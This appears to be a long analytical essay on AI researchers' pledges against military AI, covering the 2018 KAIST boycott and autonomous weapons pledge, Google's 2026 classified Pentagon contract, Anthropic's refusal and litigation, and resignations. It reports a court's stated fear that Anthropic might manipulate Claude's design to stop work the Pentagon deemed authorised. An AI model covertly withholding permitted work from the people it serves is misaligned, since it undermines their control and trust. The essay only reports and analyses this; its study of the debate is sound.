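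The exclusions in Google's AI principles lasted almost six years and eight months, far longer than the Maven contract. They were never meant to keep Google from working with the armed forces, and by 2025 it was already working with the Navy, the Air Force and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. After Google deleted the exclusions, employees could no longer cite the principles against a weapons project. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

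Belfield had doubted in 2020 that the employees' influence would last. Universities were training more AI specialists, which would weaken each one's bargaining position unless demand grew as fast. He also wondered whether newcomers would share the values of a community that had been small enough to meet at the same few conferences. As companies and governments settled their positions on military AI, those positions would become harder for outsiders to change.

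### After Maven: closed channels and a wary Pentagon

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks the company learned from the protests. She told journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google "very much started to crack down on internal communication". She said it closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that employees now find it harder to organise.

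Channels like these had made the 2018 protest possible. Employees had learned of the contract from internal message boards, and the petition had circulated for weeks through the company's communications systems. Laura Nolan had left over Maven, so she probably heard about some of the closures from former colleagues. Google may have had other reasons for the closures. The company did not respond to Beatrice Nolan's request for comment.

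She also blamed layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry, which have made technology workers easier to replace and less willing to take risks. Protest at Google has also become more dangerous. The people who left over Maven in 2018 had resigned, but in 2024, according to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*, the company fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

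On 18 March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven under pressure from its staff. A former official said some in the administration worried that Google could back out again, even if it agreed to let the military use its AI widely. They had a new reason to worry, because several of Google's leading AI researchers had just signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company, in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

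This is the best evidence that the Maven protest had an effect after 2018, one that Google could not undo by rewriting a policy. Customers may choose a competitor if they doubt that a supplier will finish a job, so the petition, though it bound nobody, gave Google's staff some influence over a negotiation eight years later. But it also gave Google's managers a reason to prove their reliability by refusing to give in to the next protest.

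The officials' doubts did not amount to a ban. A week before the Times article, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) reported that Google was quietly expanding its Pentagon business and was about to supply AI agents for unclassified work to a workforce of three million.

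## What did the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge bind its signers to?

In the spring of 2018, while Google's staff were petitioning against Maven, academic AI researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean university over a weapons laboratory. They called it off within a week, after getting the assurance they wanted. That July, several of them signed a much broader pledge about lethal autonomous weapons, and it has proved much harder to say what would count as keeping it.

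### The boycott of KAIST

KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI on 20 February 2018 with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. According to local news reports cited by Fortune (2018), the partners were expected to finish software for missiles, armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines by the end of the year.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. He waited two weeks and then asked other researchers to join a boycott, as Hsu recounts in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*. In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) declared that they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".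 In the meantime they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to any project involving it. The organisers counted 56 signers from 30 countries, although the published list has 57 names. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but nobody based in South Korea.

The letter came out on 4 April. By the next day Shin had said that KAIST did not have "any intention to engage in development of lethal autonomous weapons systems", as Conn (2018) reported in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*. He also promised that KAIST would not do research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh at first thought KAIST's reply left "some questions unanswered", according to CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’*. On 9 April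 the signers accepted the assurance and ended the boycott.

The boycott was easy to end because the signers had asked for little. KAIST did not have to close the centre, cancel its agreement with Hanwha or let anyone inspect the research. Shin denied that KAIST had ever meant to build such weapons, so he could give the assurance without giving up anything he admitted to wanting. Refusing would have done him more harm, because the boycott covered all of KAIST's roughly 60 professors working on AI, including any who had nothing to do with the centre.

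No one showed that the threat terminated a "killer robot" project, though the headline on Hsu's article says it did. Russell said the assurance was the best the researchers could hope for "short of repudiating the contract itself", and that many signers thought they would have to monitor KAIST to see whether the assurance meant anything. But their condition only required Shin to give the assurance, and they had no agreed way of finding out what the centre did afterwards. If he had broken his word, they would have had to organise a new boycott.

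The boycott took effect at once and ended when KAIST met the boycotters' condition, whereas an engineer who promises to resign if her company signs a certain contract does nothing unless it signs.

### From a request to a promise

Researchers had spent years asking governments to deal with these weapons. In July 2015 thousands of them signed an open letter calling for a "ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Walsh released it with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and its backers included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter asked for a ban but did not commit its signers to refuse any work themselves. In August 2017 more than 100 founders of AI and robotics companies sent the UN a similar request.

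The Institute announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at a large AI conference in Stockholm. At launch, about 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and 160 organisations from 36 countries had signed it, according to Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. By August 2026 the count had reached 5,218.

Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work.

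Most of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is an argument that machines should never make "the decision to take a human life." The signers' moral reason is that others, or nobody, would be culpable for the deaths. Their practical reasons are that such weapons could become instruments of oppression by removing the risk and difficulty of killing and making it harder to attribute, and that a single group could start an arms race that the world has no means of managing.

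The signers then call on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. Because such rules are "currently" absent, the signers themselves promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. They ask companies, leaders and other individuals to join them.

The word "currently" makes the promise sound like a stopgap. If governments agreed on rules that allowed some autonomous weapons, one signer could argue that the promise had served its purpose and lapsed, while another could point to the word "never" in the opening statement. The text gives no end date that would settle the disagreement.

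### What the wording leaves open

The pledge describes lethal autonomous weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Conn's announcement explicitly excludes drones under human control, and also systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a person. The pledge does not state these exclusions, so a signer who read only the pledge would not have known about them.

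"Participate" is fairly clear, at least for people who work directly on a weapon. "Support" is vaguer and could mean anything from financing a weapons factory to speaking in favour of one. For Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament who was among the first signers, the promise presumably concerned what he said and how he voted. But it is unclear whether voting for a large defence budget would count as support if a small part of it paid for autonomous weapons.

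The biologists' pledge of 1987 covered only help given "knowingly", but the 2018 text has no such qualifier. Read literally, it could make signers responsible for uses of their work that they knew nothing about, which was almost certainly not the intention.

The pledge also does not specify what signers must do if their employer starts making these weapons. Declining to join the project might be enough, or they might have to resign, on the view that anyone who keeps a company running supports what it makes. The KAIST letter was clearer about what its signers had to do, because it listed the visits and projects they would refuse.

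Organisations also signed the pledge. Google DeepMind's signature could bind its own management but not the rest of Google. It is unclear from the pledge whether University College London's signature restricted what its professors could work on or only what the university did in its own name.

Nobody checks whether signers keep the pledge, and its text names no one to settle disputed cases and sets no penalty for breaking it. Signers have to judge their own conduct, often when their salary depends on the answer.

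### Three test cases

A signer who writes code that picks out targets in a drone's camera images has broken the pledge if the drone then attacks without anyone's approval, because the signer has helped to develop a lethal autonomous weapon. If the code only marks possible targets for a soldier to choose from, as in the Maven Smart System, the weapon falls outside the definition. But the recognition software may be almost identical in both cases. A signer who knows that the customer plans to remove the soldier's approval later is helping to develop an autonomous weapon, even if the first version requires that approval. One who knows only that the customer could remove it has a better defence, though the academics who wrote to Google about Maven would have found it unconvincing.

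Suppose the signer improves a general-purpose AI model and the armed forces license it. The signer never works on a weapon, and most of the model's users want help with letters or software. A narrow reading of the pledge allows this work. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, which signed the pledge, seems to have been thinking of dedicated weapons when he criticised "systems whose sole use is the deployment of lethal force", a description that doesn't fit a general-purpose model.

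The broad reading counts supplying an essential component as support. Taken to its limit, it would implicate nearly everyone. In 2026 investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer in a Russian drone that had apparently chosen its own target. Nvidia does not sell the device in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). It would be odd to say that a chip designer in California had therefore broken the pledge.

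A model supplied under contract is different, because the seller knows who the customer is and can set terms. If the contract bars lethal autonomous weapons and the company can tell whether the customer is complying, the signer has a fairly strong case for having kept the pledge. If the contract permits any lawful use, the signer is relying on the customer not to use the model for such weapons. Supplying the model then looks like support if the customer is known to want them, but whether it counts as support is a matter of opinion if the customer's plans are unclear. Google's signers faced this situation in April 2026, when the company agreed to any-lawful-use terms with the Pentagon.

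The pledge doesn't clearly require signers to avoid all shares in weapons firms. It mentions "trade", but trading in weapons isn't the same as trading in the companies that make them. Investing in a start-up that builds autonomous weapons plainly supports their development. But buying a few existing shares from another investor gives the company no money, and a pension fund may hold shares without the signer noticing. Some investors do treat ownership as involvement. Norway, for example, excluded Hanwha from its sovereign wealth fund on ethical grounds.

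The cases can also overlap. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in stock, so an engineer who improves a model that the military licenses may also own part of the company.

The 2018 pledge was harder to apply than the physicists' pledge of 1985 because it named a kind of weapon rather than a source of money. The weapon was what the signers objected to, but much of the work that goes into building one also has other uses.

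### Did the signers give anything up?

The Institute counts signatures but not refusals, so its figures would not show a signer who quietly turned down a job with a drone company. The best-known departures over military AI are poor evidence of the pledge's effect. The dozen people who resigned from Google over Maven left before the Institute announced the pledge. Liz O'Sullivan left Clarifai in 2019 over the company's military work, and she might well have done so without any pledge.

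Company policy is also hard to attribute to the pledge. Google's AI principles had ruled out weapons almost six weeks before the pledge's launch in Stockholm, so by signing, DeepMind promised something close to what its parent company had already announced.

One criticism of the pledge is that most signers gave up nothing. Academics who studied scheduling or machine translation were not expecting offers from arms companies, and neither was the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs innovation prizes. Many of the 2018 signers had no opportunity comparable to that of the physicists of 1985, most of whom could have applied for the money they refused. The form on the Institute's website also invites visitors to add their names "to express your support", which suits a petition better than a promise.

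The criticism is weaker for the signers at Google. The company had just been through a fight over a military contract and might well seek another such contract. These signers had real influence over what it built, so they might one day have to give something up to keep the pledge.

The organisers were counting on stigma rather than a shortage of labour. Tegmark hoped that AI could help the world "if we stigmatize and prevent its abuse", and said that weapons that decide to kill people should be dealt with in the same way as bioweapons. The pledge also refers to "stigmatizing and preventing" an arms race. Signers can create stigma without each making a sacrifice, provided enough respected people treat a kind of work as shameful that others become reluctant to be seen doing it. Bengio had made a similar argument about the KAIST boycott, whose most important side effect, he thought, was to educate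 people, governments and organisations.

KAIST is good evidence that the label could hurt, because its president disowned "killer robots" within a day of the letter's release. But an army at war depends much less than a university on the goodwill of foreign colleagues. Not everyone agrees that the weapons deserve a stigma, either. The ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, but some experts argue that such weapons are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026).

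### Eight more years of talks

The signers hoped their example would encourage governments to make a similar commitment in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Many more states support rules on autonomous weapons than in 2018. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported that 22 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban in April of that year. The Institute later listed 30 such countries beneath the pledge, including China but neither the United States nor Russia. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November 2026, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument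 on autonomous weapons*. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a binding instrument could regulate some autonomous weapons without banning them all.

The majority did not get its way. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the changes in wording show most of what happened. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".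 Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. They have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might view the outcome negatively. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Tegmark said that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

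The pledge can't fairly be blamed for a Russian veto. It is also hard to credit it with the 98 states, because the UN secretary-general, the Pope, the Red Cross and a long-running campaign had also been pressing for rules. Researchers' disapproval may have helped to persuade governments that had no such weapons and didn't want to face them, but it did not persuade the United States or Russia, which have large programmes and want fewer limits on developing these weapons.

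### The weapons now in use

Some weapons could choose and fire at targets long before the pledge. Hsu mentions sentry guns and systems that shoot down incoming missiles, which armed forces use defensively, usually with a person making the final decision. The war in Ukraine has extended autonomy to attack, with both sides fielding drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and steer themselves towards them (McAuliffe, 2026, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*). In most known cases, an operator has still chosen the target.

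On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and three civilians died. Ukrainian investigators concluded that its operators had programmed only an approximate destination and that AI took over on arrival, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The investigators worked out from unencrypted images and code in unexploded drones that the software could recognise objects such as propane tanks and steer towards them. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian abuses, but the New York Times photographed the computer module, and Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at a Washington think tank, considered the Nvidia chips the best evidence yet that Russia was experimenting with AI. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused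 by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first such deaths Ukraine has documented.

This drone exposes another weakness in the pledge's wording. It selected and attacked a target without human intervention, so it fits the description in the text. But it was apparently looking for a propane tank, and Conn's announcement had defined the weapons as ones that identify, target and kill a person. A programmer could therefore claim that the pledge didn't cover the drone. That is a bad interpretation, because the drone killed three people even if its target was the tank beside them.

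Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. McAuliffe thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years.

The pledge probably did little to slow the Russian drone's designers. The module inside the drone costs a few hundred dollars, and the designers didn't need help from signers like Hassabis or Bengio to get software that could spot a propane tank.

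## What happened to the promises when Google signed with the Pentagon in 2026?

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept any-lawful-use terms, which let the government use a model for any purpose the law permits. The deadline was 8 July, according to Alex Turner in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, spent the spring trying to stop Google from agreeing.

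The word "lawful" gave less protection than it seemed to. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that American agencies can legally buy people's data from brokers and feed it to an AI model, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Turner warned his colleagues that the terms would also allow lethal autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic refuses

The Pentagon had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in military operations since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept the new terms by the 27th. Anthropic refused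 on the 26th. These dates come from a later court opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, although the government could simply have bought from another company. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

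OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It had publicly supported Anthropic's limits and claimed its contract protected them too, but Turner notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to any lawful use. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreements for AI on its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

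Anthropic's two prohibitions were company policy, not a pledge by its staff. Turner takes the company's refusal to drop them as proof that a company can keep an ethical commitment under pressure. The refusal also showed other companies what they might lose by keeping one.

### Anthropic's two court cases

Anthropic sued in March, challenging Hegseth's two designations in different courts. He had made each under a different procurement law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief.

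Anthropic has won the California case so far. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation at issue there and Trump's ban on federal use while the case continued, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as Huamani (2026) reported. She called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

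The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. The decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

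On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling leaves American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

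### What Google agreed to

News of Google's classified contract broke on 27 April. Google had not announced it internally, and Turner found out at 11.45 that night from a group chat on Signal.

When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes", according to Hassabis, who is quoted in Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. That condition was much stricter than the pledge DeepMind signed in 2018, which covered only lethal autonomous weapons. Selling Gemini to the Pentagon for classified work is plainly inconsistent with the 2014 condition as Hassabis described it, but it is unclear who, if anyone, could still have enforced it.

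The new contract mentions the two uses Anthropic had prohibited. According to Nolan, it describes Google's technology as "not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", and adds that the Pentagon "should not" use it for either purpose. Experts told her that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

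Suppose the Pentagon connected Gemini to a system that chose human targets and attacked them without anyone's approval. If the contract had a binding ban on this, the Pentagon would be in breach, and Google could demand that it stop and perhaps end the contract. Under the wording Google accepted, the Pentagon would only have disregarded a recommendation, and it might deny even that by arguing that its oversight was "appropriate".

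Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, read Google's contract as also requiring the company to remove any safeguards in its models that stop the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's contract did not appear to include such a clause, and it seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. However, OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock cautioned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

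Even a binding ban would have been difficult to enforce on a classified network, because the supplier might never learn that the ban had been broken. Google's managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get access only through an interface, not the model itself, but Turner guesses that the interface runs on servers inside the military's secure system, where Google cannot see what anyone asks. He adds that Amodei still does not know what role, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

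An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on something like a drone. He was more worried that if companies handed over general-purpose models with few limits now, they would find it much harder to tighten the terms when the models became more capable.

### Three documents with many signatures

Google employees signed three documents opposing the Pentagon's terms or its treatment of Anthropic. None seems to have been a collective pledge to refuse work.

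In late February, Turner and a few friends organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. They wanted Dean to oppose a deal that lacked limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Turner does not mention any promise by the signers. The New York Times reported on the petition, but Turner has not published the full text because he had told colleagues it was private. He now regrets requesting protection from surveillance only for Americans, which he considers too small an opening demand.

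In March, AI professionals, including staff of Google and OpenAI, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, organized by the non-profit Protect Democracy. Although they worked for Anthropic's competitors, the signers said as experts that its concerns were legitimate. Eighteen of them worked at DeepMind, and Turner had recruited eight of those, including Dean. The brief committed them only to an opinion, but they gave it publicly while Google, their employer, was still negotiating with the Pentagon. Google filed no brief of its own, though Microsoft did.

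Of the three documents, only this one had a recorded effect on the negotiations, which was to revive the Pentagon's old worry that Google might back out. Turner believes he contributed to that hesitation. If so, he delayed the deal at most, since Google signed the following month.

In late April, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified AI work. They argued that refusing was Google's only reliable way to prevent misuse, according to Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. They did not propose other terms. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven petition collected in 2018. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had never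 heard of the letter and many did not know about the contract.

Google replied with a memo from Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. He agreed that current AI tools were not suitable for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. But he did not say what safeguards applied to the Pentagon contract or how anyone could check compliance on a classified system. The company told staff that it worked with the military "proudly" and would continue to.

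### Turner's attempt to move one man

Turner had been trying something different from a mass petition. Almost everything known about his plan comes from his own account, in which he is open about his anger at several of the people he describes.

Turner began in January, after federal immigration officers shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to their agencies. He thought Google's executives had learned to withstand petitions and sit-ins and would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left. But he believed AI projects depended on a few people who were hard to replace, so he might need only ten of them, or even one. He chose Dean, who had been Google's thirtieth employee and had publicly condemned Pretti's killing.

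He wrote to Dean on 9 February. Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud division. He did, but none replied. Dean agreed to have lunch with him in March.

By then the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic, and Turner's main aim was to keep Google from accepting the same terms. Managers repeatedly told him not to worry, saying Google's leaders cared about these issues and would not sign. He wrote a memo arguing that they would, citing the company's many government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases, and a time it had voluntarily given immigration officers a student protester's information. He doesn't think the memo persuaded anyone senior.

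Turner based his argument for the lunch on the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, in which Dean had promised neither to participate in nor to support their development or use. Turner reasoned that if Google supplied the Pentagon with an AI model and kept no right to rule out such weapons, Dean would be supporting them as long as he stayed. So Turner did not need to persuade Dean to resign over the contract, because "in a sense, he'd already agreed to quit over it". Dean only had to tell Pichai so before Google signed.

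Turner treated the pledge as if it were conditional and the contract had triggered it. The pledge's text is unconditional, though, and some signers could perhaps keep it by moving to unrelated work. But Dean was helping to lead Gemini, the product the Pentagon wanted, and it is hard to see how he could have kept that job without improving Gemini. Turner's inference was therefore stronger for Dean than it would have been for most of Google's other signers.

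Several senior employees told Turner that they would take a stand if Dean did. Turner wanted their support to encourage Dean but did not want the plan to depend on them. If the plan needed several people to threaten to leave, he thought, Pichai could offer some of them large retention bonuses, and the others would stay too because they would not know who was still committed.

Turner also expected Pichai to ask Dean what it would take to keep him. If Dean only said "don't sign a bad deal", he might get a bad contract that looked slightly better. So Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page framework with contract language and a way of enforcing it. It had these main parts:

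- Google would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not specific targets, but would still allow uses such as missile defence.
- The chief scientist would appoint a body to review government contracts. The cloud division would get two of its seven seats, and the body could not delay a deal by more than ten days.
- Management could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose that it had.
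- Management could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found that were still unresolved.

Turner included some less important provisions that he could give up in negotiation. One expert on the law of military AI called the framework "actually pretty good" and suggested improvements. The body would have had no veto, but Turner wanted to make it embarrassing for Google to abandon its limits quietly, as it had with the 2018 principles.

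Turner brought the framework to a lunch with Dean in Mountain View on 17 March and proposed that Dean lead the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner won't discuss the rest of their conversation, so readers of his essay can't tell whether Dean thought the pledge required him to leave.

On 1 April he sent the framework directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply to his message, and when he reminded them, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. Google signed a few weeks later, and he never heard what the senior staff thought of the framework.

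Turner had no more success outside the company. At a conference in Paris on 25 February, he asked Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons and a signer of the KAIST letter, for a public statement. Russell agreed to seek one from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he had founded. The association promised its members a poll but never held it, and made no statement. One of its officers told Turner that it would have to wait until after Anthropic's deadline, and later that Anthropic's refusal had made a statement unnecessary. Yoshua Bengio's office declined to make a statement and gave no reason.

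### Did Dean ever threaten to leave?

Turner believes Dean could have stopped the contract and guesses that he never threatened to resign. Turner argues that the contract would include at least some binding limits if Dean had made that threat.

This is weak evidence about what Dean said in private. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for insisting on binding limits, and Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework. Dean may have threatened to leave, and Pichai may have decided that losing him was less dangerous than fighting the government. OpenAI's contract is the best evidence for Turner's view. If it does contain a guarantee on surveillance, Google might have obtained one too with more pressure from inside the company.

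Turner answers that Google could have walked away if the Pentagon refused. He concedes that xAI would still have supplied its models, but thinks a second refusal from a company of Google's size would have encouraged the rest of the industry to resist. His prediction can't be checked because nobody tried it.

### Could a signer stay at Google?

Dean, Hassabis, Shane Legg and other senior signers of the 2018 pledge stayed at Google when it signed the contract. Turner gives them three honest options: publicly explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer stand by it and why, or leave. He rejects staying at Google in silence while their names remain on the pledge.

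One defence is that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it. A company that sells the Pentagon email, for example, doesn't necessarily support every weapon that officers discuss by email, and in 2018 Dean himself was willing to sell the defence industry products like Gmail. Turner replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He argues that Google's staff are trying to build the world's best model for a military that wants autonomous weapons, and that the company chose to give up control over how the military uses it. He adds that in 2026 the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marines.

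No public evidence shows that Gemini has become part of a lethal autonomous weapon, so a signer can honestly deny having helped build one that exists. But the signer has no guarantee of finding out if that changes, and Gemini is much more useful for picking targets than email is. A signer who relies on this defence should at least say so publicly, which is Turner's first option and a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

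Hassabis has defended Google's military work in general, arguing that the company needs to work with democratic governments so that their values prevail. Turner calls this a false choice, because Google could have offered the Pentagon a lot of help while refusing certain uses. Anthropic's experience weakens Turner's argument somewhat, since the Pentagon did not accept even two prohibitions from a supplier that was otherwise willing to help.

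Hassabis's argument is a reason for giving up the pledge. If democracies must have the best military AI, including autonomous weapons, then nobody should have promised in 2018 to refuse such work. People may change their minds about that, especially after eight years and a war in Ukraine. But after co-writing the post that removed the exclusions, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed" about Google's principles. According to Turner, Hassabis now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Google can hardly apply that test to the individual uses of a model when it doesn't know what they are.

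The last defence is that signers can do more good from inside. Hassabis first wanted DeepMind's safety to depend on formal rules and tried to place it under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis then told his biographer that he preferred to build trust and have a seat "at the table" when safety issues came up. Turner asks what that seat has produced, given that the classified contract contains no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns. He concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse.

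Google did stop bidding for at least one military contract, for drones, apparently because of an internal ethics review. Turner credits the company for this but denies that it excuses the classified deal. A review can catch an obvious weapons project because someone has to propose the project first. Under any-lawful-use terms, the Pentagon can start using Gemini for a new purpose without proposing it to Google, so the reviewers would have no proposal to assess.

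Turner also thinks that signers who stay do some harm, because everyone who deals with them learns that they will not act when their own limit is crossed, which makes their next promise less credible. The behaviour of Pentagon officials in March supports him. They were wary of Google because of what its staff had done eight years earlier, and they presumably also noticed how few people left in 2026.

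### The people who left

Turner could no longer work once Google signed, and he left on 9 June. He had already been wondering in February whether he could do better safety research elsewhere, and he thinks he would have stayed only a few more months even if Google had not signed. Leaving was still a sacrifice, since he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay in July. He does not say that he had signed the 2018 pledge.

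At that point he knew of one other person who had left over the deal. René Mayrhofer, the director of Android platform security, announced his resignation on 7 June. In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*, Mayrhofer (2026) recalls signing the 2018 letter against Google's Pentagon work and quotes the old AI principles at length. He objects that the current American government has repeatedly broken international law while claiming "any lawful purpose", and that Google's management now decides such matters without internal debate. He also blames management for abandoning the company's goal of carbon neutrality, so the contract was not his only reason for leaving.

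Mayrhofer had never been much involved in Google's cloud business. He arranged to stay until 31 August to finish or hand over his projects, but said he would "immediately disconnect from any work on AI systems" linked to the Pentagon deal, according to *Only choice to resign* (2026). Google therefore lost an expert on phone security, but his resignation probably took very little labour away from the contract.

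Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, took longer to leave. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids, and had begun to question her role when she learned of Google's contract with Israel. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became known, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and urged her colleagues in a farewell letter to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Later that month, EconoTimes cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to. Some who stayed at DeepMind sought union recognition.

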